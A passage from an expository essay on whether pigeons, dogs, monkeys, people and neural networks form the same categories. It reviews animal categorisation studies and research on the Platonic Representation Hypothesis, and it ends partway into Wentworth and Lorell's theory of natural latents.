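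No simple rule would have sorted the slides. The trees appeared in every New England season, near and far, and sometimes only in part. The water ranged from the Atlantic to small puddles. The slides without trees included pictures of celery and a vine on a wall, and those without the woman included pictures of her husband wearing her scarf.

After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions with only new pictures. On average, a pigeon had about an 85% chance of pecking faster at a slide with a tree than at one without, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 79% for water and 79% for the woman. The pigeons did about as well as they had with a mixture of old and new slides, so they hadn't simply memorised the pictures.

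The pigeons had seen about 700 pictures by then, far too few for a learner with no preferences among possible categories. But 700 random labelled examples would be enough for a learner that starts with as many as 79 trillion or so candidate categories, by the learning theory guarantee described earlier. So a pigeon might have had no category of trees before training and built one during it from features it could already see.

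Other pigeons needed fewer examples. In 1972 Malott and Siddall trained pigeons with one or two dozen pictures of people, and the birds then recognised people in new pictures. In an unpublished experiment by Cerella, pigeons may have learned to recognise silhouettes of oak leaves from one positive example and 40 negative ones. These results are better evidence that some categories come easily to pigeons before they are given any labels.

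Researchers disagree about what the pigeons learned. Herrnstein and colleagues couldn't find a visual element, such as a colour or texture, that all the pictures of trees had in common, as the traditional explanation requires. The pigeons recognised trees that weren't green or leafy, and they rejected celery, which is both. Herrnstein and colleagues proposed that pigeons respond to clusters of features much like those people use, with no single feature necessary. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce such a category to a few visual features or dimensions. Other critics object that a pigeon may not see a photograph as a picture of anything. If so, it could sort photographs of trees without connecting them to real trees.

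Herrnstein and colleagues tested how well the pigeons' categories matched their own by choosing one set of slides they themselves found easy to sort and another they found hard. Nine of the 11 pigeons did little or no better than chance on the hard slides. Only four did better than usual on the easy slides, and two failed to sort them at all, although both had just been through the hard set. The researchers concluded that the categories did match, but only partly.

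Pigeons also fail to learn some categories that people find obvious. In an experiment by Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues, pigeons failed to learn in 49 sessions whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve. They had limited success later, after the researchers coloured the inside bright red and then darkened it in stages. "Inside" is much easier to define than "tree", so the categories that pigeons learn easily are not just the ones with short definitions.

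Pigeons must have some inborn preference, but it can't be a fixed list of categories, because they have learned to pick out fish, which don't live in their natural environment, and the cartoon character Charlie Brown. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that inborn constraints narrow the range of categories a bird will infer from a set of examples. They add that two animals that form the same category from the same examples must share these constraints. This fits Wentworth's hypothesis, which allows for shared priors. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so any constraints they share would have to be either very old or useful enough to have evolved more than once.

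### Dogs that learn the names of toys

In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer reported that Rico, a border collie, could fetch more than 200 items by name. Griebel and Oller (2012), in *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, describe how Rico could also respond to a name he had never heard by choosing the one new item among several whose names he knew. Kaminski and colleagues also presented evidence that he remembered such names later, and concluded that he had learned them by fast mapping, as children do.

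That conclusion is controversial. Rico could have chosen the new item without learning its name, either because he already had names for all the others or because he liked new things. Critics also doubted that such dogs understand a name outside the fetching game in which they learned it, or when a different person says it.

John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported in 2010 that another border collie, Chaser, knew the names of more than 1,000 objects. Most of these names belonged to single toys, so they were more like "Fido" than "dog". Learning such names shows that a dog can tell many objects apart and remember a sound for each, but not that it sorts them into human categories. Chaser could also connect a word such as "toy" with a category of objects, which is closer to what Wentworth needs.

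Researchers now call these animals gifted word learners. According to Michigan Public's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping* (2026), one of them, a border collie called Basket, knows the names of over 200 toys. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, had owners teach six gifted word learners the names of six new toys in a week, and later 12 in a week. The dogs typically learned the names and still remembered them one and two months later. Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024), in *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, tested five dogs on 12 names they had learned two years earlier, and the dogs remembered between three and nine.

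Some of these dogs can learn a name that nobody is teaching them. *How dogs learn by overhearing*, an announcement from Vienna's University of Veterinary Medicine (Vetmeduni), describes an experiment with ten gifted dogs. Owners named two new toys while playing with the dog, and discussed two others with another person while the dog was nearby. The dogs heard each name for eight minutes in total, over several short sessions. Seven of the ten learned the names in both conditions. In a second experiment, the owner showed the dog a toy and put it out of sight in a bucket before naming it, and most of the dogs still learned the name. A dog can therefore connect a word with a toy it can no longer see. However, eight minutes of naming is much more than the one to three examples in Wentworth's account of toddlers.

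Most dogs show no sign of these abilities. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* tested 20 ordinary dogs that, according to their owners, knew an average of five object names. Each dog had to fetch or look at whichever of two familiar objects the owner named. The dogs did better than chance as a group, but only one did so reliably on its own. Claudia Fugazza, who studies gifted dogs, told the American Kennel Club that she had looked for dogs that knew only three to five names but found none, because dogs that learn a few quickly can go on to learn hundreds.

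The rarity of these dogs weakens Wentworth's claim but doesn't refute it. An ordinary dog that never learns the word "ball" may still tell balls from sticks and just be bad at attaching sounds to things. Even a few gifted dogs are enough to show that a brain unlike ours can learn names for things we have names for, but not that dogs in general form the same candidate meanings as people. These dogs are also an unusual sample, mostly border collies that live with people and learn names for toys that people made and chose.

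### What a dog takes a name to cover

A dog that knows the name of one toy must decide which other toys the name covers. Toddlers usually extend a new name to things of the same shape. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) tested whether a dog does the same. The dog was Gable, a border collie who knew the names of 43 toys. His owner spent ten minutes teaching him that a furry, light blue object was a "dax". The researchers then set out pairs of objects, some of which differed from the dax in size, texture or shape, and the owner asked Gable to fetch a dax.

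In ten trials, one object was the size of the dax and the other was larger, and Gable brought the one that matched every time. When only one object had the right shape, he brought it once in eight trials, though in some of these that object was the wrong size. He also chose by size when the researchers repeated the test with different objects and a new name, bringing an object of the right size in 13 of 18 trials. Some of the wrong objects in this set were smaller, so he wasn't just picking the smallest one.

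Gable later took the dax home and practised its name for 39 days. After that, he chose the object with the right texture in eight of ten trials, just short of statistical significance. He no longer chose by size, and he still showed no preference for shape.

Gable's choices don't seem to be explained by poor eyesight, since dogs can tell objects apart by shape, or by the toys whose names he had learned, since their shapes varied about as much as their sizes and textures. van der Zee and colleagues suggest that size and texture mattered to him because he explored objects with his mouth, while people identify objects mainly by sight. They had taken care to remove differences in scent, which might otherwise have mattered even more. One dog can't represent the species, but Gable shows that a dog can learn many object names without developing a preference for shape.

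Wentworth could reply that the test objects were unnatural, because the researchers had deliberately separated features that usually go together. Apples resemble one another in shape, size, skin and smell, so Gable and a toddler might extend "apple" to the same fruit even though they rely on different features. That seems right for typical apples, but the two would differ over whether to call a crab apple or a wax apple an "apple", because each has only some of these features.

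Other dogs have applied words to new objects according to how people use them. *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025), an announcement from Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, describes an experiment with seven gifted dogs. Their owners taught them two words, such as "pull" for a varied group of toys used for tugging and "fetch" for another group used for throwing. The owners then played both games with new toys that also looked different from one another, without saying either word. When later asked for a "pull" or a "fetch", the dogs chose the right new toy more often than chance.

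The dogs sorted the new toys by use while nobody was naming them, so this is partly the kind of learning Wentworth has in mind. But they had already learned the words from named toys, which may have taught them to pay attention to the games. The categories also came from people, since the owners decided which toys to tug and which to throw. And the dogs may have understood "pull" as the name of a game and fetched whatever reminded them of it.

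### The same pictures in human and monkey brains

Researchers can study how animals group things without training by recording brain activity while the animals look at pictures. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) compared two monkeys and four people who saw the same 92 images of animals, faces, body parts, plants and artificial objects. They studied the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to objects at a late stage of visual processing. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, and the people watched for colour changes in a small cross, so neither species had to sort the pictures.

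The researchers recorded 674 single neurons in the monkeys and used a scanner to measure activity in 316 small volumes of each person's brain. They made a similarity matrix for each species from the patterns of activity and correlated the two matrices. The table gives the correlation for all the images and for some groups of them.

| Pairs of images compared | Correlation between monkeys and people |
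|---|---|
| All 92 images | 0.49 |
| Animate things, including faces and body parts | 0.51 |
| Inanimate things | 0.20 |
| Images of humans | 0.66 |
| Images of other animals | 0.35 |
| Human faces only | −0.05 |
| Animal faces only | 0.12 |

A clustering program that had no information about categories found similar groups in both species. It separated animate from inanimate things, though not perfectly, and found smaller clusters of faces and bodies among the animate ones. It grouped animal faces with human faces, even though the images looked very different. Simple models based on colour and shape didn't produce these groups, and neither did activity in an earlier visual area of the human brain. The agreement between species also extended within groups, where most correlations were well above zero. The last two correlations in the table were not reliably different from zero, but each rests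 on only 12 images.

This is better evidence of shared grouping than the pigeon experiments, since nobody rewarded the monkeys for separating faces from fruit. It is weaker evidence about why the grouping is shared, because humans and monkeys may have inherited this part of the brain, with its preferences, from a common ancestor. People also chose the pictures, and animate things and faces are much broader categories than "apple". An earlier study showed the same monkeys over 1,000 images and found finer groups, but it did not compare them with human groupings.

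Similar brain activity also doesn't establish that monkeys have the same concepts as people. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* points out that neurons in this area respond to parts, shapes, colours and textures, and that moderately scrambled pictures activate the equivalent human area almost as strongly as intact ones. The activity may therefore reflect visual features that members of a category tend to share. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that people tend to judge objects as similar if they produce similar activity in this area, but that this activity doesn't fully account for their judgements.

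### Different senses and different needs

Monkeys see much as people do, but other animals get different information from the same surroundings. A bat that finds its way by echoes learns about shape and distance but not colour. A dog can smell who last held a ball. Wentworth's weak hypothesis doesn't predict that such animals will share all of our categories.

But it does suggest which categories minds with different senses should share. An apple differs from a banana in shape, smell, taste and feel, so an animal could tell them apart through almost any sense. A red ball and a green one may differ only in colour, which a bat relying on echoes could not detect. Animals with different senses should therefore agree most about categories whose members have many features in common, and least about categories that only one sense can detect. People born blind fit this pattern, since they disagreed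 with sighted people more about animals' colour than about their other features. But they had also learned from language, so animals would provide a cleaner test.

Species with similar senses can still differ in how they distinguish things because they have different needs. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' experiment, images of different human faces produced more distinct brain activity in people than in monkeys. Monkey and ape faces showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was too weak to be reliable by itself. Both species seem to group faces together, but each may make finer distinctions among faces of its own kind, which it most needs to recognise.

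Food is a simpler case. Chocolate is food for people but poisonous to dogs. If a dog and its owner each have a category of things good to eat, the category plays much the same role in both minds but applies to different things. The hypothesis can allow for this, because what is edible depends on the eater as well as on the world. It would still predict that both could learn to recognise chocolate.

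Allowing for differences in species' senses and needs makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because a defender could attribute any disagreement to these differences. Stronger evidence against it would come from two species that can perceive the same features and have similar uses for the objects, but still group them differently when those features occur together.

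## Whether neural networks form the same categories

Researchers can choose exactly what a neural network learns from, whereas they can't keep a pet dog from ever seeing human objects. They can train one network on pictures and another on text, then compare how the two arrange the same things. If both arrange apples, dogs and cups similarly, that supports the fifth step of the language-learning argument, unless people put that arrangement into both sets of training data.

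### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current debate goes back to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and better networks would recover more of the world that produces them. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the idea to early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks did better at many tasks but didn't know why.

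In one test, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks. Those that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar embeddings, while the weaker ones varied more. In another test, they gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language model, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two networks had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision networks.

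The highest score was 0.16, or one or two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 for guessing. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why networks might come to arrange data in similar ways. Each task a network must do rules out some arrangements, so fewer will work for a network that does many tasks. If one arrangement is best, a larger network is more likely to find it. Networks also tend to fit data in simple ways, which may keep a large one from learning a needlessly complicated arrangement.

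They back this up with a proof for an idealised world. In this world, every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A network learns by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this perfectly, multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives

similarity of a and b = PMI(a, b) + constant

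where PMI is the measure of co-occurrence used earlier for words. In this world, two events have the same PMI whether the network sees them or reads about them, so a picture network and a text network would end up with the same table of similarities, apart from the constant.

Real pictures and sentences don't match up one to one, because no photograph can show "I believe in the freedom of speech" and captions leave out some of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues expect two networks to agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information, and they found that more detailed captions raised the agreement scores. Colour fits the theory better, since arranging colours by how often they occur together in small photographs gave roughly the same layout as language models learn from text, and both layouts resembled human colour perception.

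*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that, even if networks do converge, researchers have reached no consensus about what they converge on. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence is compatible with a much weaker claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The language-learning argument needs only this weaker claim, as long as those structures include the categories that people name.

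### How scores can rise without more agreement

Networks can score high on a comparison even if they have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes, both of which become stronger as networks grow.

One cause of accidental similarity between networks is the length of their embeddings. A large network may use thousands of numbers for each item. If a test has only about a thousand items, two unrelated sets of embeddings will partly line up by accident. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by accident grows roughly in proportion to the length of the embeddings divided by the number of items. The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score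 by accident.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that the picture of an apple might go with the caption of a bridge. They compute the best match over all layers again, repeat this many times, and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. Then

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

and any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose two pairs of networks both score 0.40. If the threshold is 0.05 for the small pair and 0.30 for the large pair, their calibrated scores are 0.37 and 0.14.

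They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as the original study. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's ability. Procrustes distance measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
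| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours in common | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Most of the apparent growth in overall similarity was therefore an effect of size, but the growth in shared neighbours was not. The number of shared neighbours expected by chance depends on how many neighbours and items are compared, not on the length of the embeddings. When Gröger and colleagues looked at distances within small neighbourhoods, they found no agreement. They conclude that networks increasingly place the same things near one another, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that matched completely would also share neighbours.

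### What happens when there are closer neighbours to find

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks could agree on it because there is no closer match. In a collection of millions, the vision network's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

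*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with larger collections. It compared a language model with DINOv2, a vision network that learns from pictures without labels or captions.

| Items to search | Agreement on ten neighbours | Agreement on the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Agreement between two language models, or between two vision networks, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so searching more items doesn't automatically cause the collapse. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But Koepke and colleagues reply that networks with the same representation would agree about close neighbours as well as distant ones.

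Agreement held steady when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the items as the collection grew. They use this to reinterpret the result of Gröger and colleagues, whose ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are also about 1%. In a collection of 15 million, 1% would be 150,000 items. On this reading, the agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories, even though researchers call it local.

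Broad agreement might be enough for Wentworth, because a toddler who learns "car" doesn't need to tell one make from another. The most relevant test is at the level of everyday nouns. Koepke and colleagues came close with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words and averaged each network's embeddings for every class. The similarities between classes correlated at 0.79 across vision and language, compared with 0.94 for the two vision networks that agreed least. So vision and language networks arrange these classes in much the same way, though they agree less than two vision networks do.

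Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse structure but organise the details differently. The difference between the two levels is less clear in their figures. Agreement about the photographs within a class was 77–85% of the level that vision networks reach with one another, and agreement between classes was about the same, at 84% (0.79 compared with 0.94). When they compared all the photographs at once, agreement was only 51–58% of the level among vision networks.

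Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that Huh and colleagues never expected networks to agree about information that only one of them receives. But agreement rose with caption length only up to 100–250 words, and a gap remained. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains part of the disagreement but probably not all of it, although even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph contains.

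The hypothesis also predicts that better models will agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. Newer models that did better on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic agreed with DINOv2 less than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by commonsense completions or by predicting Wikipedia text. They varied only the language models, so improving the language and vision models together might still bring them closer.

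Agreement also varies from picture to picture. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original hypothesis, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the embeddings of four vision networks to fit one another as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the networks still placed each picture. For the pictures on which the vision networks agreed most, agreement with language models was up to twice as high as for the others. Averages may therefore hide a set of things that many kinds of networks represent similarly. It would support Wentworth's argument if these were the things toddlers first learn to name, but Hosseini and colleagues haven't yet identified what the pictures have in common.

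### Agreeing on neighbours but not on distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted shared neighbours with overall similarity, but their measures differed in two respects. The neighbour measure covers small regions and ignores distances, while measures such as CKA cover the whole collection and depend on how similar the items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences.

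They needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, they connect all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then calculate the fraction of links that two networks share. In the earlier example of three fruits and two pets on a line, system A links apple–pear, pear–plum, plum–dog and dog–cat. System B links apple–plum, plum–pear, pear–cat and cat–dog. The two systems share two of the four links, so the score is 0.5.

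You et al. applied this to 204 pairings like those of Gröger et al. After calibration, every pairing shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The researchers then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. Under a fairly strict rule, which gives a link a weight of 0.39 if the lengths differ by 10%, the average score fell to 35% of its original value and the score for shared neighbours fell to 39%. Any such rule must lower the scores, but the tendency of larger models to score higher also weakened as the rule became stricter.

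They conclude that the networks share relations across the whole collection, not just within neighbourhoods, while agreeing much less about distances. The weaker agreement about distances seems well supported. The claim about the whole collection is less certain, because the spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why the two measures ranked the 204 pairings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The test also used only 1,024 items, so the shared links may again reflect broad kinds.

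Word learning depends more on which things a network groups together than on exactly how far apart it places them. Two networks that group apples together could both learn "apple" from a few labels. They could still classify a crab apple differently, since where a category ends usually depends on distance.

### What untrained networks have in common

A network's connections start out with random strengths. If two networks already agree before training, their later agreement may come from their design rather than from what they learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models and 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each network's internal state at the last position of each problem and compared the networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

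Untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. Untrained networks also scored higher on the neighbour measure, 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that the shared design makes networks alike from the start and that training makes them less alike. On this view, the similarity that remains after training comes from the shared design and the statistics of the data, and isn't evidence that the networks have converged on a model of reality.

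The CKA scores are uncalibrated, and each network's state contains more numbers than there were problems, so chance could account for some of the 0.864. It can't account for the neighbour scores, which would be below 0.01 by chance. The untrained networks evidently share something, but it may be trivial. A random network can still preserve crude differences in its input, such as a problem's length or which words it repeats. Two untrained networks might both place two problems close together because the problems are long multiple-choice questions, while two trained networks might do so because the problems are about heat. The trained networks could really share this grouping by subject even if their score is lower.

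The result also depends on how researchers select and average the states. Elsewhere in the study, trained networks score between 0.83 and 0.90. So the comparison is a good reason to test untrained networks as a control, but it doesn't show that training makes networks less alike in what they have learned.

Usama and Chang also found that trained networks were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830). If networks were alike because they had captured the same reality, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. This was true only of mathematics, perhaps because it allows fewer ways of reaching a right answer. Similarity also fell from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a network's state began to predict whether its answer would be correct. The networks seem to take in a problem in similar ways and then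 process it differently, so they may meet the similarity standard without their concepts playing the same role.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tried to translate text embeddings from one model into those of another without using any text that both models had processed, which is harder than comparing similarities. *Representing Beauty* (2025) reports that they succeeded and that they call the possibility of such translation the strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is stronger because it requires more than a few shared neighbours. The overall arrangement of embeddings has to contain enough information to determine where each one belongs in the other system.

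The method trains one translator in each direction. A translated embedding has to look like a typical embedding from the target model, and translating it back has to return roughly the original. These conditions alone wouldn't prevent the translators from swapping apples with pears in both directions, so they must also preserve how similar the texts are to one another.

This can work only if the arrangement has no near symmetries, for the same reason that nobody could match the twelve evenly spaced hues without a label. The method also needs many embeddings from each model, and the two sets of texts must cover similar subjects. If one model had processed only recipes and the other only court rulings, the translator might match pastry with property law just because both are large groups.

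Jha and colleagues translated mainly between models trained on text, which may have read much of the same writing. Their success is good evidence that different text models arrange meanings alike, but weaker evidence that a learner without text would do so. Some researchers have matched vision with language without using paired examples. According to Koepke and colleagues, Schnaus and colleagues did this with collections of about 100 categories, and such results do not scale to large and varied collections. People had also already divided the pictures into the categories to be matched.

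### Comparing networks with people

Networks could agree with one another and still differ from people. One way to compare networks with people is the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. After collecting many choices, researchers can work out which features best explain them, such as being an animal or being edible.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and a model that also handles images. The features that explained the choices were mostly easy to interpret, and the objects fell into groups similar to the ones people form. In the same year, Florian Mahner and colleagues used the method on vision networks. Many of the features were again easy to interpret, but the networks relied more than people on visual properties such as colour and texture,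 and less on what kind of thing an object is.

The training data for the models in Du's study included what people write about animals and food, so it isn't surprising that they grouped objects as people do. Mahner's main network was trained on photographs labeled by people, yet it arranged objects differently from people. Townsend's networks also named faces correctly but differed in which faces they treated as similar, so a network can learn human labels without learning which things people find similar.

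Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of language models with data from classic experiments on categories. The models' groups matched broad human categories such as birds and furniture well above chance. The models were much worse at reproducing typicality judgements, such as that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. A model with the right groups but the wrong typical members could still learn to apply "bird" from a few labels, but it might generalise badly if a child's examples are typical birds and the model doesn't treat them as typical. *The Grounding Gap* found that more recent language models still differed from people in the properties they listed for abstract concepts.

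Other researchers compare networks with brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used brain scanners. Most of these studies gave a person and a network the same story or picture, then fitted a rule that predicts the person's brain activity from the network's state. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions improve by a roughly constant amount each time the network's size doubles. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a language model comes close to its best predictions after only 100 million words of training, about as many as a person hears while growing up.

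López-Cardona and colleagues judge that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis overall. But one of the studies they review, by Lin and colleagues, used untrained networks of the same size as a control, and the advantage of larger networks then shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar effect when they corrected for the length of embeddings. The trend with size is therefore a poor argument for convergence with the brain, although trained networks may still capture something real about how people process language.

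### Categories that networks inherit from people

A neural network and a person may agree about what counts as a dog because the network got the category from people. If so, their agreement is little evidence that networks form the same categories on their own. The network could get the category from people in several ways.

Language models get human categories most directly, from text by people who already had them. If people had a word for dogs and red chairs together and wrote about them as one kind of thing, a model trained on their writing would probably group them too. Vision networks trained on labelled photographs get human categories as the right answers. Networks trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, get them in a less tidy form. Two networks trained in these ways can agree with each other, and with people, because both learned from human categories.

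Removing the words doesn't remove all human influence. People choose what to photograph, usually put one object in the middle, and photograph together the things they use together. Tomatoes grow on vines, but many pictures show them next to cucumbers in a salad. A network that learns from such pictures might group tomatoes with vegetables because cooks do. Researchers add to this influence when they test networks on pictures chosen to represent human categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers also often aim for systems that think and perform like people. Designs that led to very different categories may never have been published.

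Vision networks trained without labels or captions don't inherit human categories in the most direct ways. DINOv2 learns by giving similar embeddings to different views of the same picture, and masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. DINOv2 still agreed with language models far more than expected by chance, so a network doesn't need names or captions to form some of the same groups. Huh and colleagues found higher agreement for CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, as one would expect if captions pass on some human structure.

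But DINOv2's developers assembled its 142 million training pictures partly by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing collections. One of these was ImageNet, whose pictures people had gathered by category. The network was trained without the category names, but those names influenced which pictures were in its training data and how common each kind was. Its agreement with language models is therefore evidence that labels aren't necessary for such agreement, but much weaker evidence that it would have found the same groups in pictures nobody had selected.

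The recordings from children's head cameras come closer to being independent of human categories. Nobody arranged those scenes to illustrate categories, yet the visual network that Frank and colleagues trained only on such video could sort clear photographs of common objects almost perfectly. The recordings are still not fully independent, because homes are full of things that people designed to differ. A cup and a spoon, for example, look different partly because they serve different purposes. Animals, plants and stones would make a fairer test, since nobody designed them to match our words.

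All these influences should make networks more like people and more like one another, which makes disagreement easier to interpret than agreement. The picture and text networks in Koepke and colleagues' study had both learned from material that people produced, yet an item's close neighbours still differed between them. Shared human influence can't explain that difference, though it can explain much of the agreement about broad kinds. No one has yet measured how much of that agreement would remain for a network trained on scenes that people neither built nor chose to film.

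## When two learners are guaranteed the same concepts

Comparing networks, animals or people can show how closely those particular minds agree, but not whether an untested mind would agree with them. Wentworth and Lorell approach that question mathematically in their 2025 paper *Natural Latents*. They take fast word learning and signs of convergence among neural networks as evidence that minds often share concepts, and they look for conditions that would guarantee it. For two learners, Alice and Bob, the conditions guarantee that anyone who knew the state of Bob's concept could translate it, by computing the state of Alice's.

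### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob study a closed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the position and velocity of every molecule in a chunk at one end, and X₂ the same for a chunk at the other end. X₁ and X₂ are related, because fast molecules at one end make fast molecules at the other more likely. Alice explains this with a latent variable L, the temperature.

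Temperature mediates between the chunks. Once Alice knows it, the molecules at one end give her no further information about those at the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

Temperature is also redundant, because Alice could work it out from either chunk alone. For some pair of rules f₁ and f₂,

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Other summaries of the gas meet only one. A complete record of the molecules at one end mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from the other end, so it isn't redundant. A yes-or-no record of whether the gas is hotter than 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because it leaves out the exact temperature that the two chunks share.

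The main theorem is that anything that mediates determines anything redundant. With two observables the proof is short. Let M be any mediator and R any redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose M has the value m. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, and the probability that both equal some value r is the product of their separate probabilities. But the two are always equal, because both are R. So

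P(R = r | M = m) = P(R = r | M = m)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given M, every value of R is either impossible or certain. M therefore determines R.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, any mediating latent Bob uses will determine it. For example, if Alice's latent is temperature, Bob's might be temperature on another scale or the complete record of the molecules at one end. Alice's temperature can be computed from either.

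Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if every latent variable Bob might use determines Alice's, then Alice's must be a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It counts as a mediator, because once he knows X₁, he can't learn anything more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. So X₁ must determine Alice's latent variable. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well, and those two facts together are redundancy.

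This half of the result depends on letting Bob make such an extreme choice. No toddler remembers every detail of one scene to predict the next. If real minds use a narrower range of latent variables, they may share some that aren't natural, perhaps because they have the same kind of brain.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob's record of the molecules determines Alice's temperature, but nobody could recover the record from the temperature. If both have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information, though they may arrange it differently. Bob could give every temperature its own arbitrary code number, and he and Alice would then fail the similarity standard even though they could translate perfectly.

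Wentworth and Lorell expect that minds will often look for natural latents, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit an agent that must predict one part of the world from another with limited capacity. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit an agent that needs conclusions that don't depend on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell present both arguments as intuitions rather than proofs.

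### Nearly natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. For example, two flips X₁ and X₂ of a coin with unknown bias have none. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so only a constant can be determined from either flip alone. A constant doesn't mediate between the flips, because a head on the first makes a head on the second more likely.

Longer observations help. In an example from *Natural Latents*, Carol starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority, unless the coin is almost fair.

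Wentworth and Lorell quantify the exceptions by entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. H(R | X) is the uncertainty about R that remains after learning X. Carol had 1 bit of uncertainty about the first batch's majority before any flips, and seeing the second batch leaves her with 0.058 bits. Under the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty a mediator leaves about a redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. The bias should therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, which is twice 0.058.

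The approximate version matters for words because few everyday categories would pass an exact test. A learner who has seen only one dog, with three legs, can't tell that dogs usually have four, but could after seeing a thousand dogs.

### Sorting irises twice

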